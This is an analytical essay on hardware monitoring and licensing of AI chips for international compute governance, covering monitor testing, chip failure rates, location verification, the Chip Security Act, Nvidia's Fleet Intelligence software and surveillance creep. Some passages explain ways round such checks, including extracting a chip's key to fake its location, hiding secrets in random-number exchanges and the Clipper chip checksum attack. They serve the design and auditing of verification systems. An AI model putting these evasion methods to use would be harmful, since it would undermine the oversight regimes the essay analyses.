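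Some of the dummy workloads should break the rules on purpose, because a monitor that always reports "compliant" would pass every test that used only workloads that followed the rules. Engineers could exceed the test threshold, disconnect a chip halfway through or load a file with a false history. Meta's engineers tested a diagnostic tool in a similar way by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in training jobs, and the tool identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time.

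A drill runs the whole activation procedure with a dummy workload, so it also tests the people involved. The states should collect signatures from all ten key holders, even though activation needs only six. Otherwise up to four keys could go missing without anyone noticing. The cryptologists didn't discover that they had lost a key until they tried to count the votes. A drill also gives an intruder a predictable time when an active monitor will attract no suspicion, so the activation file should expire within hours, and the operator should compare everything on the outgoing line with the expected answers.

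Spreading drills over the year would be better than holding them all on one day. Golay shows that staggering the tests of two backup units lowers the average and peak chance that both are broken at the same time. If the states tested a twelfth of the sites each month, a firmware error common to all the monitors could also come to light within about a month, instead of staying hidden for up to almost a year with a single annual drill.

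**Permanent operation.** Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device could regularly send an "all OK" signal, mainly so that someone can investigate possible tampering when the signals stop. With a weekly signal, a fault that stopped the device would go unnoticed for half a week on average, and such faults would make devices unavailable about 0.02 per cent of the time on average. The signal confirms only what the device has checked about itself. If it includes a real FLOP count, the monitor has to watch customers' work all the time, so the states have given up dormancy to gain reliability.

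Constant use doesn't reveal every fault either. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case the error affected 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion. A monitor with a similar fault could send a wrong count every week with no other sign of trouble, so even an active monitor needs occasional tests with a known answer.

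For states that want to keep monitoring off, yearly drills with dummy workloads seem the best compromise, provided engineers also bench-test every firmware version. On the assumptions above, about 99 per cent of monitors would work at any given time, leaving aside failures caused by errors the monitors share.

### A chip that runs only with a licence

A chip that needs an operating licence avoids hidden faults because it uses its licensing circuits every day. If those circuits fail, the chip stops, so the owner notices at once and has to deal with the failure.

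Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that sends data left or right. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero, and the part it controls doesn't work.
2. Each block generates a 128-bit random number, and the owner sends these numbers to the authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of states.
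3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that block's number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its wiring. If the signature is valid, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million. That is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, and Petrie estimates that the blocks would take up about the same share of the chip's area.

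The large number of blocks makes the chip more secure but gives it more ways to fail. Suppose each block fails on average once in 10 million years, and a single failure stops the chip. With 10,000 blocks, the expected number of failures per chip is

10,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.001 a year

About 0.1 per cent of chips would stop each year, or 1,000 in a million. If each block failed once in a million years, about 1 per cent would stop. Petrie doesn't give a failure rate for blocks, so these rates are illustrative. A chip that could work around a few failed blocks would be much more reliable, and an attacker would still have to defeat thousands of others. However, the chip would need spare circuits to replace the failed ones.

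A design error would be worse than random failures because it could affect every chip, and an update couldn't rewire the circuits. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects chip designers to control this risk as they do for other standard circuits. He also suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that an attacker who finds a weakness in one kind can't unlock the chip. But if every kind has to work, a flaw in any one could stop the chip from working.

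### Lost keys and cut connections

If the authoriser loses its private key, it can't sign new licences, and every chip with the matching public key stops permanently once its allowance runs out. An update could replace the public key in a monitor but not in these chips, because Petrie's main design makes the key part of the circuit. Petrie recommends encrypted backups of the private key in several places, certified hardware for storing it and strict control of physical access.

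To protect against theft, he also suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using separate keys would also limit the damage from losing one, but it makes a loss more likely. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in a year, a single key for a million chips creates a 1 per cent chance that all of them are disabled. With 20 keys for 50,000 chips each, the chance of losing at least one key is about 18 per cent, but the expected number of disabled chips is 10,000 a year in both cases. The states would probably prefer the batches, since they could cope with losing 50,000 chips far more easily than a million.

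Licensing on this scale would require constant use of the signing keys, which would make them harder to protect than a key that six officials take out of a safe once a year. If every block in a million chips needed one licence a day, the authoriser would have to produce 10 billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 a second, unless designers found a way for one signature to cover many blocks.

The chips also depend on a connection to the authoriser. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that there is time to restore a broken connection, and emergency delivery by satellite or on storage devices carried to the site. A longer licence protects owners better against interruptions, but the authoriser then takes longer to stop a chip.

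A power cut would be harder to handle. The allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts, so even a chip that received a week's licence an hour earlier would need a new one. If the connection failed at the same time, the data centre would stay down until someone delivered the licences. In his 2024 scheme, a chip could store several licences and would lose only the unused part of the current one when it lost power. But owners could then stockpile licences and keep running their chips after the authoriser tried to stop them.

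The exchange of random numbers could also leak secrets. Petrie notes that sending about 10 kilobytes out of each chip could worry operators of isolated data centres. With 10,000 blocks, the random numbers alone would take 160 kilobytes. An outsider can't easily distinguish random numbers from encrypted data, so a hidden function could send out secrets disguised as random numbers.

### How often AI chips already fail

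AI chips fail often enough that a few extra faults from a monitor might be hard to notice. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory were the largest category, at 22.9 per cent.

The table converts this and other published counts to yearly rates. Lablup gives the figures for its own cluster and for an earlier Meta cluster that trained Llama 3. The last row comes from *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes a year of running AI models on second-hand Nvidia V100 chips.

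| Cluster | What the engineers counted | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, up to 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 419 unexpected interruptions | About 17 |
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | About 10, assuming eight chips per server |
| Lablup, 504 B200s, 55 days | 17 failures | About 22 |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 V100s, one year | 58 incidents, of which one required a new AI chip | About 45 for all incidents; 0.8 for replaced AI chips |

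The engineers didn't all count the same things, so the table doesn't show which chip is most reliable. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites still higher hardware failure rates from IBM, of 2 to 5 per cent a month.

It is fairer to compare failures of Petrie's blocks with other permanent failures than with all interruptions, because a failed block would stop a chip for good, while many ordinary interruptions need only a restart. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 chips in which restarting the training processes resolved 73 per cent of failures. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent. The blocks might add 0.1 failures per 100 chips, which is small compared with about 10 interruptions per 100 chips, but is about an eighth of the 0.8 chips per 100 replaced in the second-hand cluster. The 0.8 figure is based on a single broken chip.

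More complex hardware may also be less reliable. *Leto* cites data showing that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100s had more memory. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, almost three times as often as the rate on 32,000 chips would suggest.

These failures matter most for monitors in sealed enclosures. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open a sealed enclosure, but broken parts need replacing. If 1 per cent of AI chips fail permanently each year, a box of eight has about an 8 per cent chance of losing at least one in a year, and a rack of 72 has a 52 per cent chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips. With two spares in the rack, the chance of ending the year with fewer than 72 working chips falls to about 4 per cent. The enclosure may need other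 spares too, since seven of the eight parts that failed permanently in the second-hand cluster were ordinary processors or network cards.

### Which costs engineers have measured

Engineers have measured how often existing chips fail and what some ordinary monitoring costs, but most figures for the proposed safeguards are calculated from published specifications.

| Cost | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
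| Interruptions in recent large clusters | Roughly 10 to 22 per 100 chips a year | Calculated from measured counts |
| Meta's fault-finding data | Usually under 1 megabyte of server memory per chip; no effect on training speed | Measured in production |
| 10,000 security blocks | About 0.5% of chip area | Estimated from transistor counts |
| Encrypting the fast links between nearby chips | About 3% of an H100's computing power | Order-of-magnitude estimate |
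| Encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory | About 11% | Order-of-magnitude estimate |
| Encrypting the slower link towards the wider network | About 0.5% | Order-of-magnitude estimate |
| Passing all the chip's traffic through a guarantee processor | None published | Unknown |
| Fault rates of monitors and security blocks | None published; 2% and 0.1% a year in the examples here | Unknown |

The encryption estimates come from Petrie and Aarne, who note that dedicated circuits might do better. They suggest that the overhead of encryption should be manageable on the links between chips but could be high for memory. Meta's result is encouraging because its tool collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds without slowing the work. However, that tool doesn't have to withstand deception by an owner, and it doesn't sit between the chip and the network. Ansari points out that the published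 literature had not addressed how much passing all traffic through a guarantee processor would slow the work.

A pilot could supply some of the missing figures. With monitors in 500 servers holding 4,000 AI chips, engineers could measure any slowdown directly. At an annual fault rate of 2 per cent, about ten monitors would be expected to break in a year, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. It would be much harder to confirm that security blocks stopped only 0.1 per cent of chips, because engineers would have to trace the cause of every interruption to find about four extra failures among some 400 ordinary ones.

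## Checking whether monitoring spreads beyond its purpose

A pilot can show how often monitors break, but it is too short to reveal surveillance creep, which can take years and often continues after the people who set the limits have left. To recognise it, outsiders need a baseline written before technicians install the first monitor. The baseline should state the purpose of the monitoring, whom it covers, what data it collects and who may see the data. Without this record, officials can claim that any new use was part of the original plan.

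### Routes of creep and their signs

| Route | What an outsider could observe | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Optional use becomes compulsory | A law, licence or sales contract excludes anyone without the monitor | A company can impose the condition without any change in the law |
| Thresholds fall | New signed settings contain a lower number, and more developers exceed it | Progress in AI can justify some reduction |
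| More agencies gain access | The list of recipients grows, or a body that isn't on it asks for data | One agency can pass copies to another |
| Stored data find new uses | Court papers or official decisions cite monitoring data on an unrelated subject | Once copies have left the system, its logs don't record their use |
| Activation is secret | Data appear on a line that should be silent, or an approver's numbered signatures have a gap | A monitor inside the chip can mix its reports with ordinary traffic |

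Falling thresholds are the hardest of these signs to interpret. Suppose that each year developers need only a third of the previous year's computing power to reach a given ability. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years just to cover the same kind of model. If the ten states cut it to 10<sup>24</sup> instead, it would be about 11 times lower than necessary, and they would start monitoring developers nobody had meant to include. Auditors should therefore record how many developers are above the threshold as well as the threshold's value.

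Auditors can't detect every expansion of monitoring by inspecting equipment. The intruders in the Greek case left traces in a switch's memory, but the bulk collection of American phone records relied on a secret interpretation of Section 215, whose wording had not changed. Auditors therefore have to see how officials interpret the rules as well as how they configure the devices.

If nine of the ten states openly approve a new question, they have amended their agreement. Auditors should still record the change, because a series of small amendments can move a system far from its baseline.

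### Locating a chip by signal delay

The American effort to track exported AI chips is the closest thing to a live test of whether monitoring spreads beyond its purpose. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

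CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares ways to check a chip's location. It favours measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The basic method has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
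3. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time between sending and receiving.
4. It calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The chip can't be further away than

signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometres. A radio signal travels at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious verifier would use that speed and set the limit at 150 kilometres.

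Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer after five milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 kilometres. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because even a radio signal would need 30 milliseconds for the round trip. The owner can delay an answer to make a chip seem more distant but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A quick answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

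CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so even a small error in estimating how long the chip takes to sign matters. At that accuracy, the method can usually identify the country, but not if the data centre is 15 kilometres from a border. It can't identify the building, which helps protect the owner's privacy.

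The method locates the private key rather than the chip itself. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on an ordinary server in Singapore and ship the chip to China. A chip that never connects to the internet won't respond, and the verifier can't tell whether someone has smuggled it, stored it or broken it. CSET concludes that location checks would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

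Under minimal disclosure, the landmark's operator would report only whether each chip was in an approved country. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. That would also keep the company that sells the chips from holding a map of the world's AI chips, though the third party would hold one.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. It would have required chip makers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

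According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. More invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting telemetry, had to wait for a feasibility study and a review. Deferring these measures kept the first version modest, but it also gave officials a list of possible next steps.

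Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who backed the bill, had called for more before it was introduced. He told Reuters that regulators should track chips and also prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He also said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

The Chinese government reacted before Congress had passed anything. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risks of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

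Within days, Nvidia responded in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its chips had any of these things and arguing that they never should. It wrote that built-in controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It rejected comparisons with features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported the statement as opposition to proposals for switches in exported chips. A Chinese customer would have needed evidence from the chips themselves to check Nvidia's denial.

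The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The department could choose periodic on-site audits alone, so the bill doesn't necessarily require the chip to send a signal. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that owners can prepare for periodic audits, and notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines. The committee text is therefore weaker against smuggling, but it also allows for less surveillance.

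The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale before any requirement took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can prove that without deploying the technology. It points to working prototypes on H100 chips, which show that the idea has been tested but not that it can withstand a smuggler who has physical possession of the chip.

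In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the requirements in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Foster's account is one participant's recollection, though it fits with what Nvidia announced later that month. He also said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect.

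The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version of the bill on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). A few days earlier, Beijing had denounced the plan to add three export-control measures to the bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

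On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval needed, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text on 4 December. A day later McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, thought Congress would probably pass the measures by the end of the year.

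### Nvidia's fleet software becomes compulsory

While Congress debated, Nvidia developed the monitoring software it later named Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025 Nvidia presented it as an optional service that customers would install themselves to keep their chips running well. The program could read data but not change a chip's settings. Nvidia repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether that could prevent smuggling.

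On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang faced questions from House lawmakers, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location from signal delay and server data. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

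Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that described the programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The programme is also hard to reconcile with the distinction Nvidia drew in August 2025. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, but it is no longer optional for the neoclouds.

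The software also collects much more than a location check needs. According to Nvidia, it records how busy the chips are, how much power they use and how the links between them are performing. A classifier would use some of these measurements to recognise a large training run. Nothing suggests that anyone has used the software's data this way, but because the data already leave the site, a new use might need only a new rule and some analysis. Read-only access prevents Nvidia from using the program to switch chips off, but it doesn't limit what Nvidia or an auditor could learn from the data.

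### Whether this counts as creep

| Route | Evidence up to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Optional use becomes compulsory | Nvidia has announced a requirement for non-US neoclouds; the Chip Security Act would add a legal one |
| Thresholds fall | None |
| More agencies gain access | The records will support audits by the export-control bureau; nothing shows access by other agencies |
| Stored data find new uses | Software that Nvidia introduced to keep chips running will now support export audits |
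| Activation is secret | None; Nvidia announced the change publicly |

Whether the software's history counts as surveillance creep depends on the baseline. It has gained a compulsory use and an additional purpose since the December 2025 announcement. Much less has changed if the baseline is export law, because the rules already limited where the chips could go and Nvidia already visited customers' sites to check. No agreement fixed the software's purpose when Nvidia introduced it, so these changes can't have broken one. The evidence supports calling this an open expansion and a warning sign, but it does not yet show surveillance creep.

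If anything, the bill has moved away from wider monitoring. Its purpose is still to detect diverted chips, and the committee text allows physical audits in place of electronic tracking. Foster's licensing plan would turn a system that monitors chips into one that can switch them off, but he publicly proposed this in 2025, so it would be a return to his original aim.

Rules about renting chips are more likely to create pressure for more data. On 16 November 2026 the US administration barred China from renting large quantities of AI chips that it is not allowed to buy, as McGuire explains. A location check can't enforce that rule, because a chip in Malaysia stays in Malaysia when a Chinese company rents it. To find violations, officials need to know who the customers are and how much computing each one uses. An auditor should watch whether the government starts asking for Fleet Intelligence's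 usage data, and whether the final text of the Chip Security Act limits what the Commerce Department may do with location records.

### Two designs for contact tracing

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built monitoring systems for a single purpose and promised to keep to it. Contact-tracing apps used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close together, so that health officials or the app itself could warn people who had been near an infected person. Two designs for these apps produced very different records.

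Singapore introduced TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones exchanged temporary codes and stored them for 25 days. Users who tested positive uploaded the stored codes to the health ministry, which could convert them into phone numbers. Ministry staff then called the contacts.

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, said the data were purely for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain them for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not been thinking of that law when he gave his assurance. Ministers disclosed that the police had already used the data in a murder investigation.

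Parliament then limited police use to seven categories of serious crime and made misuse punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine of S$20,000 or both. By May 2021 people needed the app or a government-issued token to enter shopping centres and many other places. This meets the definition of surveillance creep, because in 14 months an optional health tool became effectively compulsory and the police gained access for a purpose that the government had ruled out.

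Apple and Google designed the other system and released it in May 2020 for health authorities to use in their own apps. It works as follows:

1. Each phone creates a random key every day and derives from it short codes that change every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. Phones broadcast their own codes and store the ones they receive.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the daily keys from the infectious period.
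4. Every other phone downloads those keys, works out the codes they would have produced and looks for matches in its own memory.
5. If it finds a long enough contact, the phone warns its owner.

| | TraceTogether | Apple–Google |
|---|---|---|
| What the central server holds | Users' phone numbers, and the contact records that infected users upload | The daily keys that infected users upload |
| Who can link a code to a person | The health ministry | Nobody, from the server's data alone |
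| What health officials learn | Who was near an infected person | Very little about individual contacts |

A Singaporean police officer with a court order could ask the ministry to identify someone's contacts. Given the same request, the operator of an Apple–Google server could have provided only random keys. This protection also left officials with less information, and Singapore declined to adopt the system partly because its contact tracers wanted to see how infections spread.

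The more private design could still be useful. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the app for England and Wales, which used the Apple–Google system, prevented about 284,000 cases by the end of 2020 using one method and 594,000 using another. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are large.

### Promises, laws and architecture

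The police could get TraceTogether data without any change to the system because an older law already applied to any data that the government or a user held. The minister who made the promise had overlooked that law. The ten states could make the same mistake. A treaty might reserve a monitor's log for checking the cap, but an ordinary court in the host country could still order the operator to produce it. Before technicians install the monitors, each state should therefore exempt the log from general demands for evidence.

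A law can help if it comes early, as Australia's did. The country's COVIDSafe app also relied on a central server, but in May 2020 Parliament prohibited the police from using the app's data, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Australia's intelligence watchdog later found that agencies had collected some of the data incidentally while gathering other material, but it found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. Centralised storage therefore doesn't always lead to creep, though it did make this collection possible.

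The Apple–Google design kept contact records away from central authorities, but it made health officials depend on the two companies. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to upload lists of places they had visited. Their rules prohibited apps that used the system from sharing location data. This stopped the app from expanding beyond its purpose, but it also meant that two American companies had overruled elected governments, and the companies could have relaxed their rules.

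Two months later, many Android users in Massachusetts found that Google had automatically installed the state's contact-tracing app on their phones. Google said that the app did nothing until the user turned it on. A lawsuit later accused the state of installing it on more than a million phones without permission. The app was in effect a dormant capability, and people still objected to its installation.

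Parts of a system outside the protected design can also collect data. Leith and Farrell, in *Contact Tracing App Privacy* (2021), found that the health authorities' apps generally protected users' privacy well. But on Android phones the system depended on Google Play Services, which ran in the background and contacted Google about every 20 minutes, sending data such as the phone's serial number. Similarly, an AI monitor that releases only a yes or no could share a server with fleet management software that reports power use every few seconds.

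A system designed not to store data gives stronger protection than a promise to limit how the data is used, because an official can't demand data that nobody has. Whoever signs the software updates can still change the design. If outsiders inspect the software, they can see such a change, whereas the police can obtain stored data without changing anything.

### The dispute over abuse

The FlexHEG designers defend a verification-only system by arguing that users verify deliberately, can refuse improper demands, and already face states that can watch them.

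Verification is deliberate only if the device can't answer without the operator's participation, for example because the operator has to supply the stored data. A monitor that someone can turn on remotely, as the intruders did with Vodafone's interception function, doesn't meet this condition unless the operator also has to approve each answer.

The right to refuse monitoring protects only those who have a realistic alternative, so it protects a state better than a company. China could turn away a foreign inspector and accept the diplomatic consequences. A Malaysian neocloud that rejects Fleet Intelligence may lose access to chips its business depends on, and a company that defies its own government's order can face fines or prosecution. Singaporeans could refuse to carry TraceTogether, but by mid-2021 they could not enter a shopping centre without it.

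The claim about existing powers is more convincing inside a state's own borders than abroad. A government can send police into a local data centre, but even the United States, with its large intelligence agencies, has trouble finding chips it has exported. CSET says that nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have diverted. McGuire writes that the main purpose of the December hearings was to find out how many had reached China, and that Huang did not provide a figure. A working monitor in every exported chip would give the US government information about the chips' whereabouts that it currently lacks.

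Critics argue that a government can more easily compel the use of a capability once someone has built it. Nvidia's fleet software supports this argument. Nvidia announced it as an optional service and, less than a year later, announced that it would be required, when more than 100,000 chips already ran it. Congress and the smuggling investigation would probably have forced Nvidia to do something anyway, but having the software already built made this response quick. The software also provides detailed usage data.

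The other main criticism is that a built-in capability attracts attackers. The Greek case supports this directly, and the 2024 intrusions into American phone networks show that spies value the records that monitoring produces. The risk depends on what the system stores. A database of where 100,000 AI chips are and how heavily they are used would interest thieves and military planners much more than a server that stores only a yes or no for each country.

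Nvidia's historical example, the Clipper chip, is less clear than the company suggests. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping a copy of each chip's key for investigators. The chip attached a block of data to each call that let investigators find the right key, with a 16-bit checksum to show that the block was valid. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, then encrypt calls that investigators couldn't read. With only 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible checksums, finding one that passed took less than an hour on average. The attack let users escape monitoring but did not let spies listen in, so it is an example of failure on demand. Nvidia's claim that the government's access damaged confidence in the chip is better supported.

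Refusing to build any verification has drawbacks too. The November rules also require a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which affects honest buyers as well as smugglers. If officials could reliably check where chips were, they might accept narrower rules. Critics would reply that governments could keep the broad rules and add the monitoring.

The evidence supports the critics on the downsides of compulsion and only partly supports the FlexHEG designers' claims about refusal and existing powers. It does not show that every built-in monitor leads to abuse. TraceTogether and Fleet Intelligence both collected or could decode more data than their narrowest purpose required, and neither began with a law defining what others could do with the data. A design without these two faults would test the FlexHEG argument more fairly, but nobody has built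 one for AI chips.

### An audit checklist

An auditor could use five checks to find out whether a monitor has stayed within its purpose.

| Check | What the auditor asks | When the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public activation log | Does every activation appear in a record that outsiders can read? | A device has been active without an entry |
| Fixed purpose | Do the device's questions match the baseline? | It can answer a question that isn't listed |
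| Query limits | How many answers has it given, and to whom? | It has exceeded the agreed number or used another threshold |
| Independent inspection | Who examines the devices, and who chooses the date? | The monitor's controller does either |
| Penalty for misuse | What happens to a controller who breaks the rules? | Only the data centre's operator faces a penalty |

The **public activation log** works best if devices enforce it. A monitor could refuse any activation file that arrived without proof that it was in the log, so approvers couldn't turn the monitor on without leaving a record. Web browsers already rely on a similar system, Certificate Transparency, to expose false certificates for websites. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole log. Anyone can prove that an entry is included by supplying one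 hash per level, which is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a log of a million entries. The ten states would each keep a copy of the log and compare copies, in case its operator showed different versions to different people.

Publishing the details of an activation at once could warn a cheat before inspectors arrived. The states could instead publish a hash of the file immediately and the file itself after 30 days. Outsiders would know straight away that someone had activated a monitor, and would later learn where and why.

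To check that the monitoring's purpose is fixed, auditors should compare each new firmware version with the original baseline. If they compare it only with the previous version, they may approve a series of small changes that add up to a large one. They should also ask which agencies and courts could obtain the data under existing law, a question Singapore's government overlooked.

**Query limits** stop a verifier from working out a secret total by asking repeated questions. If the agreement allows one answer a week from each site, the auditor should find no more than 52 or 53 answers per site in a year, each about a listed threshold. The auditor should count them in the operator's copy of the outgoing traffic rather than in the monitor's log.

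**Independent inspections** should come at random times, for the reason Rehman gives about chip audits. Suppose inspectors visit a site on any given day with a probability of 1 in 30, and always recognise misuse while it is going on. The chance that they catch misuse lasting *d* days is

1 − (29/30)<sup>*d*</sup>

The chance of at least one inspection during the misuse is about 21 per cent if it lasts a week, 64 per cent if it lasts 30 days, and over 99.9 per cent if it lasts seven months, roughly how long the Greek taps ran. Monthly inspections on a fixed date would be just as frequent on average, but an abuser could stop before each one. McGuire sees Nvidia's failures as a lesson in the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies, and the same caution applies to letting a monitor's maker audit it.

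The penalty for misuse has to be larger when the chance of getting caught is lower. If a week of misuse has a 21 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty must be almost five times the expected gain to deter someone who weighs the two. A fine might deter an official or a company, but a state that has stolen a rival's training secrets would probably just pay it. The other states could instead suspend the offender's signing key for two years and bar it from receiving the monitors' answers. Under a 6-of-10 rule, the remaining nine states could still activate a monitor.
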